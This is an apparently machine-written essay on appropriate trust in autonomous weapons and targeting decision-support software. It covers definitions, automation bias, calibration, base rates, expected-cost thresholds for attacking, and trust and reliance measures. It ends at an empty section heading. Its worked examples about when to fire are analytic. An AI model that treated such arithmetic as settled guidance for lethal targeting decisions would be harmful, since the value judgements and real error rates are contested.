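# Appropriate trust in autonomous weapons: evidence, measurement and law

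## Trust, reliance and the weapons concerned

Appropriate trust in an autonomous weapon is trust that matches how well the weapon does its task in the conditions where people use it. Armed forces now use software to propose targets and, in some cases, send out weapons that pick their own. Operators, commanders and the officials who buy these systems must decide how far to depend on them, and people can die if they depend on them too much or too little.

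An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. The United Nations expert group on these weapons (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed on nearly the same words in its *Rolling text* (2025). A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override, if they need no further input to select and engage a target. A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects.

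### Who relies on what, and when

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how a decision-support system might work in a targeting cell. Intelligence analysts ask the software to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby, and returns a list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians. A targeting analyst chooses one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on station. The software suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

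The analyst relies on the software when she takes the top entry on the list without reading the intercepts behind it. The commander and the lawyer rely on it later, when they accept the damage estimate, and they also rely on the analyst to have checked what they cannot.

Some defensive weapons, by contrast, fire unless a person stops them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the American Patriot air-defence missile as an example. In manual mode the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently. The purpose of such a mode is speed. Before 2023 the US Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were time-critical or came in overwhelming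 numbers, but not to select human beings as targets. The commander relies on the weapon when ordering automatic mode, and the operator relies on it for as long as she does not stop it.

A drone that finds its own target after launch may leave nobody able to intervene. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts and officials concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent out no radio signals. The experts say an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and as it approaches, its software picks out an object of a kind it has learned to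 recognise, such as a propane tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop, but it relies on the same New York Times reporting and so does not independently confirm the account.

The strike is weak evidence of machine error because, if the Ukrainian account is right, a person had already chosen to send the drone to a petrol station. But it is a clear example of early reliance. The crew relied on the software when they launched and, with no radio link, could not reverse that decision afterwards. Delay makes this problem worse. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm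 arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision still applies to a search for each of them.

The American categories of autonomous weapons depend mainly on the role of the human operator, not on technical sophistication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The human may be "in the loop" and have to approve each attack, "on the loop" and able to stop one, or "out of the loop" altogether. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator makes the final call on each target. In Ukraine, control can pass from the pilot to the software during a flight. *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), from the Czech news site První zprávy,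 describes official tests in which drones had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Products from six of the seven manufacturers passed. The operator still decides when to switch on the automatic mode, so he relies on his own eyes until then and on the software for the last stretch.

Long before an operator uses the system, other people have relied on it, including those who wrote the requirements, read the test results and approved the weapon for service. Blanchard and Bruun observe that both families of system can require people to make targeting decisions, such as which types of object count as targets, as early as design and development. The operator may not know that anyone made these decisions.

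### Attitude, behaviour and performance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do its task in a situation of risk. Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on a system by acting on its output or letting it act, whatever their attitude. Trustworthiness is how well the system does the task in the given conditions. In ordinary speech people use these words interchangeably, which does little harm in most of daily life, but with weapons it hides any mismatch between how much people trust or rely on a system and how trustworthy it is.

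An operator can rely completely on a system she hardly trusts. For example, an air-defence operator might distrust her software because she saw it label a friendly helicopter as hostile in last week's exercise. Tonight her commander has ordered automatic mode, 30 missiles are approaching, and she has no time to check each one, so she leaves the system running. Anyone who looked only at her behaviour would think she trusted it.

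Standing instructions can have the same effect. Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the US Navy tells pilots of the F/A-18 fighter to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the right angle for clearing the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A pilot who doubts the computer still has to rely on it. Conversely, an analyst may trust her software but not act on it because her unit's rules require a second source.

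A weapon's trustworthiness varies with the task and the place. Blanchard and Bruun list several reasons why AI systems fail in war: poor data from the battlefield, deception by an enemy, and use in surroundings they were not designed for. A program that recognises tanks well in open desert may do badly in a town full of lorries. An operator who trusts or distrusts a weapon in all conditions will therefore be wrong in some of them.

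### The harm on each side

Over-trust is more trust than the system's trustworthiness warrants, and under-trust is less. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking for oneself. It has two forms, acting on output that is wrong and missing things that the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, or better than the alternative.

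*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that during the war with Iran the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst who had used AI had misidentified the cargo in an intelligence report, and military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. Keating thinks this looks like a textbook case of automation bias. It may well be, but CNN did not establish how the analyst used the software or which checks they skipped, and a careless analyst can write a false report without software.

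Errors of omission are harder to see. Suppose a decision-support system leaves a clinic out of its estimate of civilian damage and gives no warning. An officer who has grown used to warnings does not check further. Nobody has accepted a bad recommendation, but the attack goes ahead based on wrong information about who is nearby.

How quickly over-trust leads to a wrongful attack depends on the system. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack the civilian unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun note that the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. This safeguard can weaken over time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators who repeatedly defer to the software may lose the ability to make complex assessments without it, which would leave them less able to catch later errors.

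Under-trust gets less attention in public debate, perhaps because the harm it causes is harder to trace to a decision about software. An air-defence crew that insists on checking every incoming missile by hand may lose the ship. A soldier who has sat through too many false alarms may ignore the correct one, and a unit may switch off a system that would have detected the family in the next building. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that decision-support systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly. If so, refusing a good one leads to avoidable civilian deaths. Similarly, in the catapult launch, a pilot who grabs the stick because he trusts himself more than the computer makes things worse. Accident investigators have had to consider human misjudgement of this general sort in the most studied air-defence disasters, the shootdowns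 of allied aircraft by Patriot batteries in 2003 and of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.

Institutions can lead their soldiers to trust a system too much or too little. According to *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review of British and allied policy, designers invite over-trust if they give a system of limited ability a good deal of freedom to act, and cause under-reliance and missed opportunities if they give a capable system too little. Krause also judged that trust in these systems within the armed forces was underdeveloped, while admitting that there was little research to go on. Building trust, which armed forces tend to see as the response to such a finding, is sensible only where the system deserves more trust than it gets, because elsewhere it would make soldiers more confident while causing them to make more mistakes.

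### Why human approval does not guarantee human judgement

The usual answer to these worries is to keep a human in the loop. Keating suggests that people who say this have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov correctly believed the alarm was false. His presence at the console helped only because he doubted the alarm, and a more obedient officer would have passed it on.

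Suppose software nominates 100 people as targets and 20 of them are civilians. An approver who trusts the software completely accepts all 100, and the 20 civilians are in as much danger as they would be with no approver. Suppose instead that the approver distrusts the software and rejects half of its nominations but cannot tell right ones from wrong ones. On average, this spares 10 civilians and 40 real targets, so one in five of the people attacked is still a civilian. The approver makes the attacks more accurate only by rejecting wrong nominations more often than right ones, which requires some reason for doubt that does not come from the software.

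Such grounds are often missing. The approver may see only the information the software has gathered, ranked by the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems shape the decision before the human is involved, and that people under time pressure find the systems' recommendations hard to verify. Approval also does not catch omissions, because the approver does not see warnings the software failed to give. Blanchard and Bruun fear that, at worst, a decision-support system becomes in effect an autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever it proposes. Keating cites press reports from Gaza that describe officers acting as a "rubber stamp" in this way.

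Kahn goes further and argues that the human in the loop gives a false sense of security. She uses the catapult launch as evidence that human control sometimes adds danger, and would rather see militaries rely on testing, training and doctrine. The example is strong but has limits as a model for targeting. A launch from a carrier deck is a narrow physical task that the navy can repeat and measure. Deciding whether the man on the roof is a fighter is a different sort of task, and the enemy has every reason to make it harder. Kahn does not propose to relieve people of responsibility, and the law would not allow it. The ICRC insists that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that decision. They keep this duty even though they may already be relying on the software's judgement instead of their own.

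Requiring a human signature will not close that gap. Requiring appropriate trust might, but only if three conditions are met. The term must be defined precisely enough for two observers to agree on whether an operator has appropriate trust. It must be possible to measure that trust, even though orders and haste hide what people really expect of a system and nobody may know for certain who was a lawful target. It must also be possible to require it by law, even though trust is something people think and legal rules mostly govern what they do.

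## How appropriate trust can be defined

Researchers have tried to define appropriate trust in machines since the late 1980s but have not agreed on one definition. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) trace part of the confusion to the difference between trust and reliance. One paper from 1994 treated calibration as the relation between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Another from the same year compared people's trust in a system with what it can do. An operator who distrusts a good system but leaves it running on orders is well calibrated by the first definition but under-trusts the system by the second.

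### Use, misuse and disuse

Much later work starts from the vocabulary that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance. An armed force would abuse automation if it halved a radar crew because new software could classify aircraft, without asking whether the remaining operators had time to check the results. Those operators might then over-rely on the software because they had no alternative.

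These terms help classify failures, and "abuse" covers people who never touch the console. But over-reliance means relying on something more than one should, and the terms do not specify how much one should. Suppose an operator lets a missile battery fire at a jet that turns out to be friendly. The outcome alone does not prove misuse. If the system had been right in 999 of 1,000 similar cases, and waiting would probably have meant losing the base, she may have made a sound decision and been unlucky. To judge her fairly, an observer needs a standard that applies before the shot.

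### Whether trust follows capability

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) judges whether trust is appropriate by how well it matches what the automation can do. The paper defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Calibration describes whether the level of trust fits the system's capability or is too high or too low. Resolution describes how much trust changes as capability changes, so it is poor if a system's capability varies widely and a person's trust in it hardly changes. Trust also varies in specificity. It can apply to a whole system or to one of its functions, and it can follow the system's long-run record or its current capability.

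An operator might use software that identifies aircraft correctly 99 percent of the time in clear conditions, 90 percent at low altitude and 66 percent under jamming. If she meets all three conditions equally often, the average is 85 percent. If she expects 85 percent every time, her calibration is perfect on average, but she under-trusts the software in clear conditions and over-trusts it by 19 points under jamming, when an enemy is probably trying to get past her.

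Trust can also match capability by luck. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, cite a stricter condition that trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An officer who believes a sales brochure may happen to expect the right level of performance, but he will still expect it after a software update makes the system worse.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The anti-radiation missile shows why a record of performance may not be enough. It generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and, according to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, usually cannot distinguish military transmitters from civilian ones. In an area with both, it may destroy a civilian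 transmitter while working exactly as designed. A crew that knew only its hit rate would over-trust it there, because they would not know that the way it finds targets gives them good reason not to fire it.

*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, measures the match between trust and capability by subtracting an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. If the gap is within a set tolerance, the person is well calibrated. A larger positive gap is over-trust, and a larger negative gap is under-trust. For example, if an operator's trust is 0.9 and the system's trustworthiness is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, she is well calibrated with a tolerance of 0.15 but over-trusts with a tolerance of 0.05. Designers choose the tolerance, and a smaller one suits riskier uses. Unless the tolerance is fixed beforehand, two observers could agree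 on both estimates and still disagree about whether her trust is appropriate. The method also requires an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, which is often harder to get than an estimate of the operator's trust.

### Predicting a weapon or understanding it

Matching trust to capability assumes that people can predict what a system will do. In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that people cannot do this for any weapon that deserves to be called autonomous. They distinguish two kinds of trust. The first is based on predictability and reliability, and suits any artefact. The second is the trust people have in each other, which is based on understanding another person's values, beliefs and dispositions. They call these thin and thick trust in the slides for a talk on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*.

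Roff and Danks argue that a soldier needs only thin trust in her rifle, because it is enough to know what it will do. She needs thick trust in the soldier beside her, because battle produces situations that no training covered, and she can anticipate him in those only if she knows why he acts as he does. A weapon that adapts may behave in new ways even in familiar situations, so its past behaviour is a poor guide. She cannot rely on understanding its reasons either, because it has no human beliefs or desires, and the usual ways of describing reasons may not apply to it, especially if it learns. Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers currently have no way to trust such a weapon and that, paradoxically, more autonomy leads to less trust. They suggest giving the weapon a specialised handler, as armies do with dogs; training it together with the whole unit; and changing development and purchasing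 so that everyone involved understands it. Armed forces may need to do all three.

How much of this applies today depends on the weapon. Roff and Danks were considering machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal. Their slides describe these machines as probably near-future. The drones that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia were simpler, if the Ukrainian account is right. Weapons like these adapt little, so their crews may need only thin trust.

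Thick trust may also require more than is necessary. Danks himself says in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that to know whether a system will do the right thing in a new situation, one must understand what it prioritises and which actions are available to it. This less human version of the requirement is close to what Lee and See call process, and an engineer could at least try to meet it. In 2022 RUSI, a British defence research institute, defined trust in military AI in terms of expectations about the machine's behaviour, without reference to its intentions or morality. It added that good performance does not guarantee trust, and that military organisation, culture and leadership also have to change.

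Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the idea of a handler and argues that trust does not require transparency. People trust each other, and their dogs, without seeing into their minds, largely through familiarity. In the same way, a tank commander may sense that something is wrong with her vehicle before she can say what. But Wood concedes that familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions, and that owners are not always the best at predicting what their pets will do. This is a serious problem for appropriate trust, because a handler who grows more confident without predicting any better is moving towards over-trust. Crews also have little chance to become familiar with an attack drone that flies only once, and a software update can change a weapon they do know.

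Wood more usefully asks what a system is trusted to do. He draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who separate performance trust (whether the system is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). A weapon that holds fire when civilians are near may strike less reliably but more ethically than one that ignores them. Similarly, a regular army unit may find a highly lethal drone trustworthy while a peacekeeping force does not, because the drone suits only the army unit's mission. A definition based on capability can cover both cases if it states the task fully. For example, if the task is to destroy a vehicle without hitting the bus behind it, holding fire when the bus would be hit is part of doing the task well.

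### Fit and control

Some tasks have no correct answer to measure a machine against. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) accepts reliability as the standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, since people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. He rejects that standard for software that predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a plan, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation.

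For such tasks, Pfaff would assess how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings. In every decision cycle, commanders would check whether the team detects and presents the relevant information, reaches plausible explanations, and revises them in response to feedback. They would also watch for drift. Pfaff cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is a good reason not to judge a system by its error rate alone, since a system that rarely fails could do more damage than a less reliable one if nobody is watching when it fails.

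Fit is a weaker guide to decisions about whom to attack. Pfaff compares trust in a well-fitted system to the trust animals have in their senses, and remarks that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive. Predators lose a meal when they miss, but a targeting cell's mistake may kill a family without hurting the unit's own chances at all. The unit could therefore adapt very successfully to its enemy and never learn to avoid such mistakes. Anyone who judges a targeting system by fit would still have to count its wrongful attacks, which requires checking whether the software identified the targets correctly.

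Benk and Sokol similarly argue that calibration assumes someone can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, the benchmark does not change, and the goals and options are already settled. For example, software may correctly label a lorry as military, but appropriate trust in that label does not settle whether to strike the lorry, follow it or leave it alone. They do not reject calibration for well-defined problems, but they object to researchers using it elsewhere without checking whether its assumptions hold.

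Lawyers and diplomats usually talk about control rather than trust. Someone who trusts a system accepts some uncertainty about what it will do, while someone who controls it tries to limit that uncertainty. McFarland, in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, observes that trust is almost absent from regulatory discussions, even though developers rely on the idea heavily. In research on organisations, he finds one view that trust and control are substitutes, so people need less control where they have more trust, and another that they reinforce each other. He suggests that the law should set limits without interfering more than necessary in how people meet them, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust a system beyond those limits.

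In remarks published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the originators of the concept of "meaningful human control" describes it as a set of processes and rules, not physical control over weapons. A commander might, for instance, confine a weapon to an enemy trench line for 20 minutes. She controls where and when it operates and trusts it to identify targets within those bounds. Her limits confine the weapon's mistakes to that area and period, and they can also make its identifications more trustworthy.

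### What a "hostile" label is worth

Suppose a classifier flags 95 percent of hostile objects as hostile, and also wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. It examines 5,000 objects along a road, of which 100 are hostile. It flags 95 of the hostile objects and 98 of the 4,900 harmless ones. It therefore labels 4,897 objects correctly, or about 98 percent, and its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. But only 95 of the 193 objects it labels "hostile" are hostile, or about 49 percent. The advertised figure is also less impressive than it looks, since a program that called every object harmless would be right 98 percent of the time.

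If the same classifier is used on a stretch of front line where half of the 5,000 objects are hostile, it flags 2,375 of the 2,500 hostile objects and 50 of the 2,500 harmless ones, so a "hostile" label is right about 98 percent of the time. The classifier itself is unchanged, and its overall accuracy is slightly lower than before because it misses hostile objects more often than it wrongly flags harmless ones.

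| Share of objects that are hostile (base rate) | "Hostile" labels that are right | All labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 71% | 97.9% |
| 16% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 95% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 98% | 96.5% |

According to Parasuraman and Riley, many false alarms occur because designers often ignore the base rate when they decide how many to accept to avoid missing a real event.

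Whether 49 or 98 percent is good enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an object with a "hostile" label really is hostile. If the officer attacks, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful attack. If she holds fire, the expected cost is p × the cost of a missed threat. Attacking has the lower expected cost when p is greater than

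cost of wrongful attack / (cost of wrongful attack + cost of missed threat).

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. The label meets this threshold on the front line but falls far below it on the road. With this classifier, about 16 percent of the objects would have to be hostile before the label alone justified an attack.

The officer on the road could look for more evidence. To be 90 percent sure that an object is hostile, she needs a second sign, independent of the first, that is about nine times as likely to appear when an object is hostile as when it is harmless. A second camera that feeds the same software may repeat the first one's mistake. The formula also leaves out checking before acting, which can be worthwhile even above the threshold. On the front line, a check that showed for certain whether the object was hostile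 would be worth making if it did less than about a fifth as much harm as a missed threat.

The ratio of nine to one is a value judgement that no test of the classifier can settle, and the law of war limits how far anyone may trade one error against the other. A ship's crew facing a possible missile might reverse the ratio, since missing a real missile could kill everyone on board. Their threshold would be 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent, and by this calculation a label that is right half the time would be enough to justify firing.

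The right level of trust in a weapon depends on the particular output and its context, and how much trust is enough to act on depends on the decision. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) notes that researchers studying decision support have mainly explained how people come to trust algorithms, and have said little about whether a specific recommendation deserves reliance.

By the same arithmetic, a commander can make each "hostile" label more likely to be right by confining the weapon to a trench line where most objects are hostile, which raises the base rate. In this case, her control justifies more trust in the labels. If she instead sends an autonomous weapon with this classifier along the road, nobody will assess each label before the weapon attacks. By launching it she accepts all 193 attacks, 98 of which will hit something harmless.

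### When nobody knows how trustworthy the weapon is

These calculations need a base rate and two error rates, and in war an officer may know none of them. Suppose she knows from intelligence only that between 5 and 30 percent of the vehicles on a road are hostile. A "hostile" label is then right between 71 and 95 percent of the time, so she can't tell whether it meets her threshold of 90 percent. Further laboratory tests of the classifier would not help, because they don't measure the share of hostile vehicles on the road. That share may also change. Once the enemy learns that someone is watching the road, its vehicles may stop using it and leave mainly civilian traffic, which makes the label less trustworthy although the software is the same.

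The error rates measured in tests hold only under similar conditions. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that a sandstorm can make a highly reliable system highly unreliable within an hour. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles, concludes that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons in operations, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and the weapons meet unexpected situations. Danks adds that engineers are good at building systems that work well in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building systems that recognise when the context has changed. The operator may therefore have to notice the sandstorm's effect without any warning from the machine.

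An enemy will also try to make the weapon fail. Danks gives the example of pieces of tape on a stop sign, which can make a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit sign, and he expects adversaries to work very hard at such tricks. If decoys on the front line raise the share of harmless objects that the classifier flags from 2 to 20 percent, a "hostile" label is right only 83 percent of the time and falls below the threshold. If camouflage instead cuts the share of hostile objects that the classifier detects from 95 to 50 percent, a "hostile" label is still right 96 percent of the time, but the classifier misses half of the threats. An officer who judged the system only by whether its labels proved correct would hardly notice this drop in detection.

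Benk and Sokol distinguish probabilities that are unknown but knowable from those that nobody can know. Better surveillance could improve estimates of the share of hostile vehicles on a road, and tests in a desert could show how sand affects a sensor. But it may be impossible to know in advance how an enemy will behave after studying the weapon.

Not knowing exactly how reliable a label is does not always matter. If the ship's crew knew only that a label was right between 71 and 95 percent of the time, the whole range would still be far above their threshold of 10 percent. But the officer with a threshold of 90 percent could not tell from that range whether the label was reliable enough. If she felt sure that it was, she would trust it more than her evidence warrants, even if the vehicle turned out to be hostile.

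## How trust and reliance are measured

A tester can assess whether an operator's trust is appropriate by asking what she expects of the system or by watching how she uses it. In *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test American defence systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than 60 trust questionnaires of widely varying quality. They recommend combining questionnaires with other measures, because people can report only what they are conscious of.

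### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian, Bisantz and colleagues built it for the US Air Force and described it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), with a journal version in 2000. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped choose 96 words related to trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and their ratings were used to cut the list to 30. Finally, 30 participants compared all 435 pairs of these words, but only ten of them did so with automated systems in mind. The 12 statements come from the groups of words that those ten people found similar.

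Jian and colleagues called this a "proposed" scale. Reviewers for a scale database at George Mason University object that participants had judged single words, not the finished statements, and that the paper reported no test of whether the scale measures trust. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) provides much of the missing evidence. In two studies, 540 people read descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car, which performed well or badly, or treated users fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were much higher for the better systems, and answers to the 12 statements were highly consistent. The paper also offers a three-statement version, which an operator could answer during a task.

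Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings, so a high score may partly reflect the questionnaire. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, but in later analyses the statements fall into two groups, roughly one for trust and one for distrust. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has re-analysed data on that basis. An average over all 12 statements can give the same middling score to an operator with no strong views and to one who is both confident in the weapon and suspicious of it. According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), researchers can easily undermine the scale when they adapt it to their own system.

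Wojton, Porter and colleagues introduced the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), designed with defence testing in mind, in *Initial validation of the trust of automated systems test* (2020). Four of its nine statements cover the respondent's understanding of what the system should do, its limitations, its capabilities and how it carries out tasks. The other five cover performance, for example "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". In separate military-affiliated and civilian samples, the answers fell into these two groups and predicted scores on related measures.

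Separate scores for understanding and performance can help a trainer. A crew that knows an anti-radiation missile's hit rate, but not how it finds transmitters, should score high on performance and low on understanding. But TOAST measures only how well people think they understand a system, so an operator who is mistaken about its limitations could agree that she understands them as strongly as one who is right.

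Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that general questionnaires miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle. Their US Army team wrote a questionnaire in which soldiers compared AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. When they analysed the answers from three events, one of the four groups of statements made little sense, and they concluded that this version might not clearly measure trust. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) notes that researchers have given little thought to how well any of these measures work in operational environments.

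Even a score that measured trust perfectly would not show whether the trust was appropriate, because a score of 5.5 out of 7 cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 85 percent. A tester could instead ask the operator to forecast how many of the next 100 objects that the software labels hostile on a particular road will be hostile. The tester could then compare the forecast with the result, and ask again about the same road under jamming to see whether the operator's trust changes with the conditions.

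### How well stated trust predicts reliance

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, trust scores and a few other factors together explained more than 70 percent of the variation in people's intentions to use AI systems, but the participants had only read about them. Similarly, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, defines trust as a decision to use a technology but measures it with a survey of senior American officers, who did not have to act on their answers.

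The link is weaker when researchers record what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance explained about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) asked 294 online participants to sort live cartridges from empty casings with the help of a program that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. In the last phase, participants decided for each block of four items whether to leave the sorting to the program, knowing that each mistake would lose them between 1 and 100 points. On average, they chose to sort by hand more often when the penalty was higher. But participants' TOAST scores were almost unrelated to how strongly their choices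 responded to the penalty (the correlation was −0.03). Three months earlier, Porter and Fealing had recommended TOAST for predicting when operators would misuse or disuse a system.

The experiment shows that TOAST did not predict how people responded to risk, but it leaves open whether TOAST predicts how often they rely on a system. A participant who always used the program and one who never did would both show no response to the penalty. TOAST scores did reflect the program's quality, falling among people who had used the 60 percent version for single items and staying about the same among those who had used the 90 percent version.

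A commander could use questionnaires to compare large groups of operators, but a correlation of 0.425 between answers and behavior is too weak to predict much about what a particular operator will do. In combat, orders and haste may weaken the correlation further.

### Recording behaviour

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction. They point out that neither measure shows whether reliance was appropriate, because neither considers whether the advice was right.

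Testers can also log how often an operator opens the raw video before accepting a label, how long she looks at it and how often she overrides the system. These records matter most for a weapon that fires unless someone stops it, because an operator who lets it fire may have checked the target and agreed, or may have been looking at another screen.

Eye tracking can help to tell these cases apart because it shows whether the operator looked at the target, though not whether she understood what she saw. Heart rate and sweating are harder to interpret, since 30 incoming missiles would raise both whether or not she trusted the software. Razin and Alexander say that measuring trust through physiology is still an area of research.

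### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose three operators receive the same 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. Each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Operator A follows every recommendation. Operator B follows 150 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Operator C follows 120 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones.

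| Operator | Final answers that are right | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| B | 180 of 200 (90%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 160 (6%) |
| C | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |

A and C are equally accurate, but if every recommendation is a "hostile" label, A attacks 40 harmless objects and C lets 40 hostile ones go. Suppose an officer thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed threat. If a missed threat counts as 1 and a wrongful attack as 9, the mistakes total 360 for A, 100 for B and 40 for C. For a ship's crew with the opposite ratio, the totals are 40 for A, 100 for B and 360 for C. B is the most accurate of the three, but the officer would do better with C and the crew with A.

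The agreement fraction can also mislead, because it can match the machine's accuracy even when a person chooses at random which recommendations to follow. B agrees with the machine in 160 of 200 cases, or 80 percent, which is exactly how often the machine is right, so B looks perfectly calibrated. Someone who followed 80 percent of the recommendations at random would have the same agreement fraction, but on average she would follow 128 right recommendations and 32 wrong ones, and only 68 percent of her final answers would be right.

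*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two kinds of mistake by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. For the figures in the table, this ratio is 1 for A and 3.75 for B. C has no score because it would require dividing by zero. An operator who hardly ever followed wrong advice could get a very high score even if she rejected most of the right advice.

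Experiments show why the two rates must be reported separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer, but less likely to resist wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The higher score is not evidence that people got better at spotting errors, because when most advice is correct, almost anything that makes people follow it more often will raise a combined score.

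### Advice that matches the first answer

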